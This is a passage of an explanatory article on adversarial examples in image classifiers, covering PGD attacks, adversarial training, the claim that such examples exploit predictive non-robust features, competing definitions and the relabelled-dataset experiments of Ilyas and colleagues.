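# Non-Robust Features: Predictive Image Patterns People Do Not Recognise, and the Claim That Adversarial Examples Are Features

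## Adversarial examples and the claim that they are features

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where changing each pixel by about one per cent can make a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one that it gives with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and researchers have disagreed about their cause ever since.

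Most early explanations treated adversarial examples as a defect in the model. In May 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by six researchers at MIT (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), argued instead that image datasets contain patterns that predict the correct label well but that people do not notice and a tiny change can reverse. The paper called these patterns non-robust features. On this account, models learn them in training because they help predict the label, and an attacker can then reverse them to make the model mislabel an image. The question is still open. In October 2025, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) described a field split between those who blame irregularities in the model and those who blame non-robust features, and proposed another explanation.

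### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list. Its input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network applies many layers of simple arithmetic to these numbers and outputs one probability per label. The arithmetic depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights.

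Training sets the weights using a collection of correctly labelled images and a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier did on one image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. Standard training uses unaltered images, without accounting for an attacker. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, a group of images from the same source that were not used in training.

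The training procedure does not take into account how a person would recognise the object. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. If a faint background texture lowers the loss, the classifier will learn to use it.

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. With three colour values per pixel, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Restricted ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with a thousand narrow classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced it because training attack-resistant models on all of ImageNet was difficult and required a lot of computation. Restricted ImageNet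 merges related classes into nine broad ones: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The dog class combines 118 of the original classes.

### Attacks, budgets and defences

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration of an adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled correctly, and added a pattern that looks like coloured static. No value changed by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The result looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet confidently classified it as a gibbon.

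The adversarial static looks random but isn't, and its direction matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared it with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

To find that direction an attacker borrows the machinery of training and swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step along it. The attack that has since become standard, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many. Suppose the attacker wants a dog classified as a cat:

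1. Start from the original photograph of the dog.
2. Compute how each pixel value should change to lower the loss for the label "cat".
3. Move the image a short, fixed distance in that direction.
4. If the image has now strayed further from the original than the rules allow, bring it back to the nearest permitted image. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat from step 2.

An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label comes out can instead take steps that raise the loss for the correct one.

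The rule in step 4 is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make as measured by a stated norm. Most work uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 0.01 lets every value in the image change by up to 0.01 at once. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets the attacker make a larger change in one place in exchange for smaller changes elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues mostly used L2, with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the larger images of Restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.5 comes to about 0.009 per value, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. For their relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10, they ran PGD for 100 steps of length 0.1. Five such steps in a straight line would already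 reach the limit, so most of the search runs along the edge of what the budget permits.

Both norms only roughly approximate what people can see. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

Their paper also gave the main defence its usual form. In adversarial training, the training program first attacks each image with PGD and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version. Formally, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the data of

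max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ within the budget,

where x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated budget. It always depends on the attack, since a feeble one flatters the model.

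The difference between the two kinds of training is large. The table gives the CIFAR-10 figures that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019, all for L2 attacks.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

A classifier that mislabels about one in twenty ordinary images gets every image wrong when an attacker can perturb each one by up to 0.5. Adversarial training prevents most of these errors but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by between four and five percentage points. L-infinity attacks can be harder to resist. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack.

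Any explanation of adversarial examples must also account for transfer, meaning that an example made for one model often fools another trained separately. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed digits to fool one small network and fed them to a second network with layers half the size. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, though it made no errors on digits altered by a larger amount of random noise. They also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. A fair share of the examples made for a network trained on one half also fooled networks trained on the other.

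### Explanations before 2019

Some explanations attributed adversarial examples to overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit chance details of its training images. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin suggested in 2016 that the boundary between two classes can extend beyond the region where real images lie but stay close to it, so that a short step out of that region crosses the boundary. If so, better regularisation, meaning techniques that restrain overfitting, should help. But overfitting had trouble explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images, since those networks should have overfitted to different details. Szegedy and colleagues had already concluded that overfitting to one model or one training sample could not be the whole explanation.

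Another family of explanations was based on high dimension. For certain distributions of data, one can prove that any decision boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs because there are so many directions in which to move, so no classifier could be robust. Such barriers may exist, but Ilyas and colleagues objected that adversarial training does produce reasonably robust classifiers on the standard datasets, which one would not expect from the theorems alone.

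Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or εmn for n values with an average weight size of m. The change to the score therefore grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. If ε is 0.01 and m is 1, the score shifts by 0.1 for ten values and by about 31 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Neural networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear around any given image for the same thing to happen.

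The success of their one-step attack kept this theory popular, but the theory has not held up well as a full account. It assumes that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in a region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the direction of attack than along a random one. The theory still explains how tiny changes to many pixels add up, but not why the weights point in the directions they do, which is the main subject of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

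### Two worlds

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attackers can fool these models because the models respond to features of the data that generalise well. A feature here is any function that turns an image into a number, and it generalises well if it also predicts the label on images outside the training set.

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, along with a reply from the same six researchers. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), describes two possible worlds, and the contrast between them is the easiest way to understand the thesis.

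In World 1, the model is sensitive to directions that do not help predict the label of a natural photograph. Suppose training has left a large weight on a quantity that is unrelated to the label. If the quantity stays near zero on ordinary images, the weight does no harm there and nobody notices it. An attacker can then produce either label by moving the quantity slightly above or below zero, and the perturbation that changes the model's answer from "dog" to "cat" contains no pattern that helps identify cats in natural photographs.

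In World 2, the model relies on directions that predict the label. The quantity with the large weight tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs, even in photographs the model was not trained on, and the weight is part of why the model is accurate. But a change too small for a person to see can flip the quantity's sign. This perturbation alters a pattern that helps distinguish cats from dogs, though a person would not recognise it.

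If World 1 were the whole truth, designers could make models robust by removing their faults, and could pursue this separately from accuracy. In World 2, some of the patterns that make a model accurate also make it vulnerable, so removing the vulnerability may reduce accuracy. World 2 can also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data will tend to find the same predictive patterns. Explaining transfer in World 1 requires an extra assumption, perhaps that networks trained on the same task acquire the same faults.

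An experiment can also distinguish the two worlds. A new classifier that learns only from adversarial perturbations should learn something useful about ordinary photographs in World 2, but not in World 1. Ilyas and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and got the result expected in World 2. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters who tried to reproduce the findings succeeded.

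The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* claims more than the MIT group was prepared to defend. In their reply to comments on the paper, the group said they had not meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They accepted that overfitting and high dimension can also produce adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had already constructed some that appear to be only faults of the classifier, and concluded that both kinds exist. The group still claims that fixing the bugs will not be enough so long as models also learn non-robust features.

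The group's other disclaimer was that models will not necessarily all learn a predictive pattern just because it exists in the dataset, and that perhaps only certain architectures can. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the data play a part in making models vulnerable to adversarial examples. When they changed only the training images, standard training produced a more robust model, which would be hard to explain if the fault lay wholly in the training method or the network's design.

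I think the weaker version is the one worth arguing about, and it is still a strong claim.

### Evidence a person would accept

Many people who use or oversee a classifier want it to be accurate and to base its answers on evidence they can see and accept, such as a dog's muzzle and ears. In World 1, ordinary training could produce such a model. Its accuracy could depend entirely on recognisable evidence, and the adversarial directions would be faults that a good enough engineer could remove. If World 2 is even partly right, some of the model's correct answers on ordinary, unaltered photographs depend on evidence that people cannot see.

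The claim that adversarial examples are features matters for attempts to explain a model's decisions. A common technique highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, and some versions smooth or constrain the result until it looks sensible to a person. Ilyas and colleagues argued that such constraints hide patterns on which the model depends. The resulting picture shows recognisable features, such as ears, but leaves out non-robust features that also affect the answer. As long as a model relies on non-robust features, they wrote, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They proposed building human preferences about features into the model's training.

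That argument assumes that robust features and recognisable features are largely the same. But the budget ε only limits the numerical distance between the original image and the changed one, and a pattern can stay predictive under every change within that limit even if a person would not notice it or accept it as a reason for the label.

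## What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

The definitions that Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019 sort features by two averages, one over ordinary images and one over images that an attacker has changed. Neither average depends on what a person can see or would accept as a reason for the label.

### The 2019 definitions

The definitions cover the simplest case, a choice between two classes, where the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is still a function from an image x to a number, but it is now shifted and scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. Without the scaling, multiplying a feature by a hundred could make it look more useful.

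The usefulness of a feature is

E[y · f(x)],

where E stands for the average over the data distribution, meaning all the labelled images that the source of the dataset could supply. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign. Because of the scaling, the average always falls between −1 and 1, and if the two classes are equally common it equals the ordinary correlation between feature and label. A feature with a negative score is no loss, since −f then has a positive one.

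Robust usefulness is the same average after the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)], with the minimum over all changes δ within the budget.

A useful feature is robust if its correlation with the correct label stays above zero under attack. It is non-robust if the correlation is clearly above zero without an attack but below zero under one. The attack has to reverse the correlation, not just weaken it, so a feature whose correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.01 still counts as robust.

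In this framework a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Ilyas and colleagues pair it with a very simple loss, minus the average of y times that total. If the classes are equally common, the constant drops out and the loss becomes

−(w₁ × usefulness of f₁ + w₂ × usefulness of f₂ + …).

The formula uses nothing else about a feature. Training can lower the loss by giving weight to any useful feature, and it treats two equally useful features the same even if an attacker could reverse only one of them. Cross-entropy is more complicated, but in standard training it has no term for an attacker either.

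Adversarial training includes a term that penalises fragile combinations of features, because the attacker must find one change to each image that works against the weighted total of all the features.

### A worked example

In a simple example, each image has only two values, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1 (an L-infinity budget of 0.1). The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The first value equals y nine times in ten and −y otherwise. The second is always 0.05y.

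Coordinate one already has mean zero and variance one. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker does best by pushing it 0.1 away from the label's sign. This lowers y · f(x) by 0.1 on every image, so the robust usefulness is 0.7.

Coordinate two equals 0.05y, a perfect but tiny signal. Dividing it by its standard deviation, 0.05, gives a feature that equals y exactly and has a usefulness of 1. The same push of 0.1 turns 0.05y into −0.05y, so the scaled feature becomes −y and its robust usefulness is −1.

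| | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy alone | Accuracy alone, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate one | 0.8 | 0.7 | 90% | 90% |
| Coordinate two | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% |

The more accurate feature is the fragile one, and a classifier that uses both is fragile too. Under the simple loss above, one step of training from zero gives the features weights in proportion to their usefulness, 0.8 and 1. On unaltered images, the weighted sum multiplied by y is 1.8 when coordinate one is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, so the classifier is always correct. Under attack, that value is at most 0.8 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.28, so the classifier gets every image wrong. Adversarial training on the same loss would keep the weight of coordinate two at zero, giving 90% accuracy with or without an attacker.

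Whether coordinate two is robust also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could change each value by only 0.04, the coordinate's robust usefulness would be 0.2 and it would count as robust. Calling a pattern non-robust therefore makes little sense without specifying which changes the attacker can make.

Gabriel Goh, who wrote two of the 2019 comments in Distill, gave a formula that makes such calculations quick. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considered linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values with weights a, divided by the standard deviation of that sum over the data. For these,

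robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × (dual norm of a) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum).

The dual norm is the most that an attacker can shift the weighted sum per unit of budget. For an L-infinity attacker it is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for an L2 attacker it is the Euclidean length of a. The formula is simple because a given change shifts a linear feature by the same amount whatever the starting image, so an attacker can shift the feature equally far on every image. Each coordinate in the example has a single weight of 1, so the formula gives 0.8 − 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.7 for coordinate one and 1 − 0.1 × 1/0.05 = −1 for coordinate two, as before.

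At least in the linear case, fragile features lie along directions in which the images vary little compared with how much the attacker may change them. Ilyas and colleagues proved something similar for two classes with Gaussian distributions, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the spread of the data.

A feature's usefulness is an average over many images, so a useful feature can still point to the wrong label on a particular image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for non-robust features that do this on unaltered photographs. They compared a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one of the same design on 50,000 ImageNet images. Only the standard model was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the adversarially trained model was right on 4.3%. When they filtered the finest detail out of the images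 in the 4.3% group, the standard model classified 31.8% of them correctly.

That is suggestive, but any two classifiers disagree on some images, and the standard model had misclassified every image in this group, so changing the images could only raise its accuracy. In another test, which bears more directly on what a feature is, Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail from a misclassified image into a different photograph. The second photograph received that image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. A non-robust feature may therefore not be something that can be moved from one image to another. The 2019 definition allows for this, because it treats a feature as a function of the whole image.

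### Looking for fragile features in real images

Coordinate two is an invented example. Goh looked for a feature like it in real data, using the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10. He took the singular vectors of the images, a standard set of directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along each, and plotted each direction's usefulness against its robustness to an L2 attacker. Directions that correspond to fine detail were both less robust and less useful. Features that were useful but fragile were, in his words, "conspicuously absent".

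Goh then built useful non-robust features in two ways. The first was to take all the directions below a certain level of robustness, give each the sign that makes it agree with the label, and add them together. Suppose 25 such directions are uncorrelated, have the same standard deviation s, and each have a usefulness of 0.1. In the sum, the agreement with the label grows 25-fold while the standard deviation grows fivefold, so the usefulness rises to 0.5. An L2 attacker with budget ε still reduces the usefulness by ε/s, as it does for a single direction, so any budget larger than half of s makes the sum a useful non-robust feature. Goh considered this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

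Goh's other construction mixed a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one. The worked example can show this with a third coordinate, equal to 0.05 or −0.05 at random and unrelated to the label. If we scale it to unit variance, average it with coordinate one and rescale the result, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.57 and a robust usefulness of −0.92. By the 2019 definition it is a useful non-robust feature, even though all its information about the label comes from the robust coordinate and the attacker exploits only the noise. Goh called this a flaw in the definition. A model that relied on such mixtures would be vulnerable because its calculation included noise, which is much closer to World 1, where the model is faulty, than to World 2, where fragile patterns predict the label.

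Single linear directions are a limited class of features, and a later search beyond them had more success. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) used the fact that an extremely wide neural network, trained in very small steps, behaves like a kernel machine, which labels a new image by its similarity to the training images. The eigenvectors of the table of similarities between all pairs of training images split the network's prediction exactly into a sum of separate functions. Tsilivis and Kempe treated each function as a feature.

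They measured a feature's usefulness by its accuracy as a classifier on held-out images, and its robustness by its accuracy under a one-step attack. Among the first 100 features for telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, many were useful but not robust, and these looked random to people. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. One seemed to represent the dominant colour of the image and another its horizontal edges. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

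This result qualifies the claim that standard training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features. The loss does not distinguish them, but training fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first, so very wide networks tend to learn robust features early and fragile ones later. Tsilivis and Kempe also tried keeping only the robust features of a standard model, but could not get a classifier that was both accurate and robust. Judging each feature's robustness separately is apparently not enough to predict how their sum will behave.

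### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran refused to use the 2019 definition, calling it vacuous. He argued in his comment that every data distribution has non-robust features under that definition, so we learn nothing about CIFAR-10 by finding them there. He added that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

Such a twin is easy to build for coordinate one of the worked example, which is always exactly 1 or −1 in the data. The twin equals the coordinate at those two values. Everywhere else, it is −1 when the coordinate is positive and 1 when the coordinate is negative. The two features are identical on the data, so the twin's usefulness is also 0.8. But an attacker can flip the twin with a tiny change to the coordinate, such as from 1 to 0.999, so the twin's robust usefulness is −1 for any budget above zero.

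The trick works because the definition accepts any function, including functions that no network would ever learn. An obvious fix is to count only functions that some family of classifiers could learn from examples. But then whether a dataset has non-robust features depends on the classifiers as well as the data, as Nakkiran also objected. This weakens the idea that non-robust features are properties of the images alone. The MIT group conceded part of this when they said that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of these features.

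The group's published reply to Nakkiran did not address the charge of vacuity, but their reply to Goh mostly answers it. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition permits Goh's mixtures, but argued that their experiments exclude them. For the shifted-label set, they perturbed each training image towards a wrong class and labelled it as that class. If the attacked model had relied on a mixture of coordinate one and noise, the perturbation would have flipped only the noise, and coordinate one would still have indicated the original class. A new classifier trained on these images would then have learned to associate coordinate one with the wrong class, and would have done worse than guessing on ordinary images. The new classifier labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

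This is a good argument, and it also applies to Nakkiran's twin. Flipping the twin leaves coordinate one almost unchanged, so training on the perturbed images would again teach the relation backwards. A feature passes the test only if the perturbation contains something that helps classify new photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these preclude the mixed kind of feature. The experiment shows that some of what the attack changes is predictive on its own, but a model could still contain plenty of mixtures as well. The test also replaces a definition based only on the data with one that depends on a particular attack, budget and network. The group accepted that a more precise definition was a matter for future work, and Goh described the problem as open for the whole field.

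### Later definitions

Several attempts replace correlation with information. An information bottleneck is a method for extracting from an image a summary T that keeps as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, added a penalty for fragility. Their method looks for the T that minimises

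−I(T; Y) + γ · I(T; X) + β · Φ(T | X),

where X is the image and Y the label. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and it registers any kind of dependence and not just correlation. Φ is Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of T shifts when the image moves slightly. For a weighted sum of pixels plus random noise of variance one, Φ is the sum of the squared weights. Coordinate one of the worked example then scores 1, and coordinate two, which needs a weight of 20 to reach unit variance, scores 400.

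This definition does not divide features into robust and non-robust. Raising the constant β penalizes fragility more heavily, which increases robustness but lowers accuracy. Smoothly rescaling T changes none of the three terms, so the method does not need the 2019 unit-variance rule.

Fisher information describes average sensitivity to very small changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change of a definite size. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) made this objection in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, and proposed measuring how much mutual information between image and feature an attacker can destroy by moving each image up to ε. In the worked example, the sign of each coordinate carries one bit. The attacker can destroy none of that information for coordinate one, but can destroy all of it for coordinate two by pushing every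 image to the same side of zero. This agrees with the 2019 definition. However, the calculation doesn't use labels. Zhu and colleagues considered this an advantage because it allows training without labels, but it also means their measure can't pick out features that are both fragile and useful.

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) applied the distinction between robust and non-robust features to units inside the network. They added noise to each unit of a late layer and adjusted the amount so that the prediction stayed the same. They called a unit robust if it tolerated more noise than a threshold based on the units' natural variation, and non-robust otherwise. They worked mainly with adversarially trained models. One such model classified 79.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly using all its units,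 34.8% using only the non-robust units, and 99.9% using only the robust units.

The last figure calls for caution. The subset of units probably does far better than the whole network because the tuning step uses the correct label, so information about the answer affects which units are chosen. The sorting also depends on the strength of the bottleneck. *Robust Proxy* (2023) found that a higher value made the robust group less accurate and the non-robust group more accurate.

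Other proposals keep the attacker but change what counts as a successful attack. An appendix to *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) calls a feature non-robust if an attacker can make its distribution for one class nearly match its distribution for the other. This test can detect differences that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose a feature is always 0 for frogs, and 1 or −1 with equal chance for trucks. Its average is the same for both classes and it has no correlation with the label, yet it separates them perfectly, and a small attack cannot hide the difference. The 2019 framework can handle this case only by replacing the feature with its absolute value.

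In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) thought the original definition of usefulness was too broad. They counted a feature as truly useful only if it also helps networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, and they scored it by its worst result across four ways of learning. The 2019 definition is the special case where the only way of learning is training with labels. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features scored 0.307 and robust features 0.791, relative to training on complete images. The stricter standard is reasonable for someone who wants features that capture what an image shows, but it is less relevant to why classifiers are vulnerable, because a classifier trained on labels will use whatever predicts the labels.

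By 2026 the term was used in more than one way. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) stays close to the original definition and calls a feature non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies networks whose target output is their own input. It calls a feature non-robust if the attack breaks the match between an input value and its target, so the definition involves no class label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses "feature" to mean a unit in the network, which is part of the classifier, rather than the information in the image that the unit measures.

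Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) give perhaps the most direct response to the charge of vacuity in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They keep the 2019 formulas but admit only "data features", which must correlate with the data distribution, and they propose a way to check whether an attack has altered any. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, measure how far a perturbation moves the copies' average prediction, and divide that by the typical distance between the predictions for ordinary images of the two classes concerned. A score near 1 means that the perturbation moves the average prediction about as far as replacing, say, a real dog with a real cat would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network.

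Nakkiran's twin would score near 0, since nothing makes independently trained networks share it. The score still depends on the architecture and training method the copies share, and Crawford and colleagues warn that it may fail where results vary a lot between training runs. They also think that perturbations that alter data features and perturbations that exploit a quirk of one network probably lie on a continuum.

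## The experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

Nobody can list all the patterns in a photograph, so researchers can't remove the non-robust ones by hand. Ilyas and colleagues instead used trained models to edit the training images so that either mainly robust or mainly non-robust features would help predict the labels. They then trained new classifiers on the edited images and tested them on unedited photographs.

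### Images relabelled to match their perturbations

The experiments that bear most directly on World 1 and World 2 pair each adversarial example with the label that the attack was aiming for. The procedure is:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, on the original images in the standard way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 assign the image to the target class, within an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3 on Restricted ImageNet.
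4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the saved images alone, again in the standard way, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a person, the saved images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

The random-label set and the shifted-label set differ only in how Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class. For the random-label set, they drew it at random from all the classes, including the true one. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog is therefore equally likely to get any of the ten labels, so about a tenth of the images keep their correct label, but the visible object gives no information about the label. For the shifted-label set, they used the next class in a fixed order, with the last class wrapping round to the first, so every dog in CIFAR-10 is labelled "frog". The visible object predicts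 these labels perfectly, but by a rule that is wrong for ordinary photographs.

The table gives the accuracy of the new classifiers on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%, which makes 64.4% look less impressive. But a model trained on the shifted-label set is unlikely to answer "dog" by default. If the labels follow the order in which the paper lists the classes, the dog photographs are labelled "cat", and only the insects, about a tenth of the images, are labelled "dog".

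### What the shifted labels rule out

The shifted-label result is the stronger evidence for non-robust features, because the visible objects work against the new classifier. The argument goes as follows:

1. Every image in the shifted-label set shows an object of one class and carries the label of the next.
2. A small perturbation cannot reverse the object's robust features, so they still indicate the original class. A classifier that relies on them will learn to call dogs frogs, and will get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong.
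3. The perturbation is the only other thing in the image that goes with the label. If it merely exploits a fault in the first ResNet-50, a new classifier can learn to detect it, but this will not help with ordinary photographs.
4. The new classifier nevertheless labels 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly.
5. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and indicate the correct class there.

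The earlier two-value example shows how a classifier can succeed on such data. With only two classes, shifting the labels means reversing them. The attack moves each value by 0.1 towards the wrong class. This flips the sign of coordinate two, which is tiny but predicts the original label perfectly, and leaves the sign of coordinate one unchanged. With both coordinates on their original scales, usefulness measured against the new labels is −0.7 for coordinate one and 1 for coordinate two.

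One step of training on the simple loss gives the coordinates weights in those proportions. On an ordinary image, the weighted sum multiplied by the true label is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when coordinate one is right and 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 when it is wrong. Both values are positive, so the new classifier is always correct, even though its weight on coordinate one has the wrong sign.

The real classifier also learned some of the misleading rule. When Ilyas and colleagues scored its predictions on ordinary photographs against the shifted labels, 16.2% matched. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 6.3% would have matched. About 40% of its predictions matched neither the true label nor the shifted one.

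As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained model in place of the standard ResNet-50. The new classifier gave the true label for only 5.8% of ordinary test images and the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, for 65.5%. This is what one would expect if these perturbations carried little useful information. Relabelling images after an attack is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

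But the control is not perfectly matched. An adversarially trained model rarely changes its answer within the budget, so most of these attacks fail to reach their target. The perturbations may therefore differ from the standard model's in strength as well as content. With random labels, perturbations from the adversarially trained model still produced a classifier with 25.2% accuracy, well above guessing. This may reflect robust feature leakage, the faint traces of robust features that an attack can add to an image. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the shifted-label set largely to control for it.

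They also read the gap between 43.7% and 16.2% as a measure of how far the classifier prefers non-robust features to robust ones. That is fair for the edited images, but the gap does not show how much an ordinary classifier depends on non-robust features. PGD pushes every image strongly towards its target class, so the non-robust features in the shifted-label set probably agree with the labels more consistently than they do in natural photographs.

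The argument also does not show whether people could recognise the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features people can identify, and that these partly explain why training on relabelled images works. If so, the perturbations would still carry information about the class, but people could recognise more of it than the 2019 account suggests.

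A more practical worry is how Ilyas and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate. They searched over several options, but they could not use held-out images from the relabelled sets to predict accuracy on ordinary photographs, because those images' labels were altered in the same way. They reported the accuracy at the end of training rather than the best accuracy reached during it. This mattered for the sets made with an adversarially trained model, where accuracy on ordinary photographs fell as training went on.

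In case their settings happened to suit the CIFAR-10 test images, they also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with a slightly different distribution. The classifier trained on the shifted-label set scored 44% there, almost the same as before, and the one trained on the random-label set scored 55%, down from 63.3%. Most classifiers lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and both of these scored higher on it than classifiers with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy usually do, so the results are unlikely to be an accident of one much-used test set.

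### Rebuilding the images from a robust model

The relabelled sets test whether non-robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues built the robustified set to test whether removing those features would make standard training produce a robust classifier. They used an adversarially trained model to decide which features to keep.

The final step of such a network is a linear classifier, which computes its answer from the activations of the layer below, a list of numbers that summarises the image. Ilyas and colleagues treated these activations as the model's features. To rebuild a photograph of a dog, they proceeded as follows:

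1. Record the robust model's activations for the dog photograph.
2. Pick another training image at random, regardless of its class. It might be a ship.
3. Adjust the pixels of the ship photograph by gradient descent until its activations are close to those of the dog.
4. Save the result with the label "dog".

On CIFAR-10 the adjustment took 1,000 steps, each of L2 length 0.1. It could change the image by any amount as long as pixel values stayed between 0 and 1, whereas an adversarial attack must keep the total change small.

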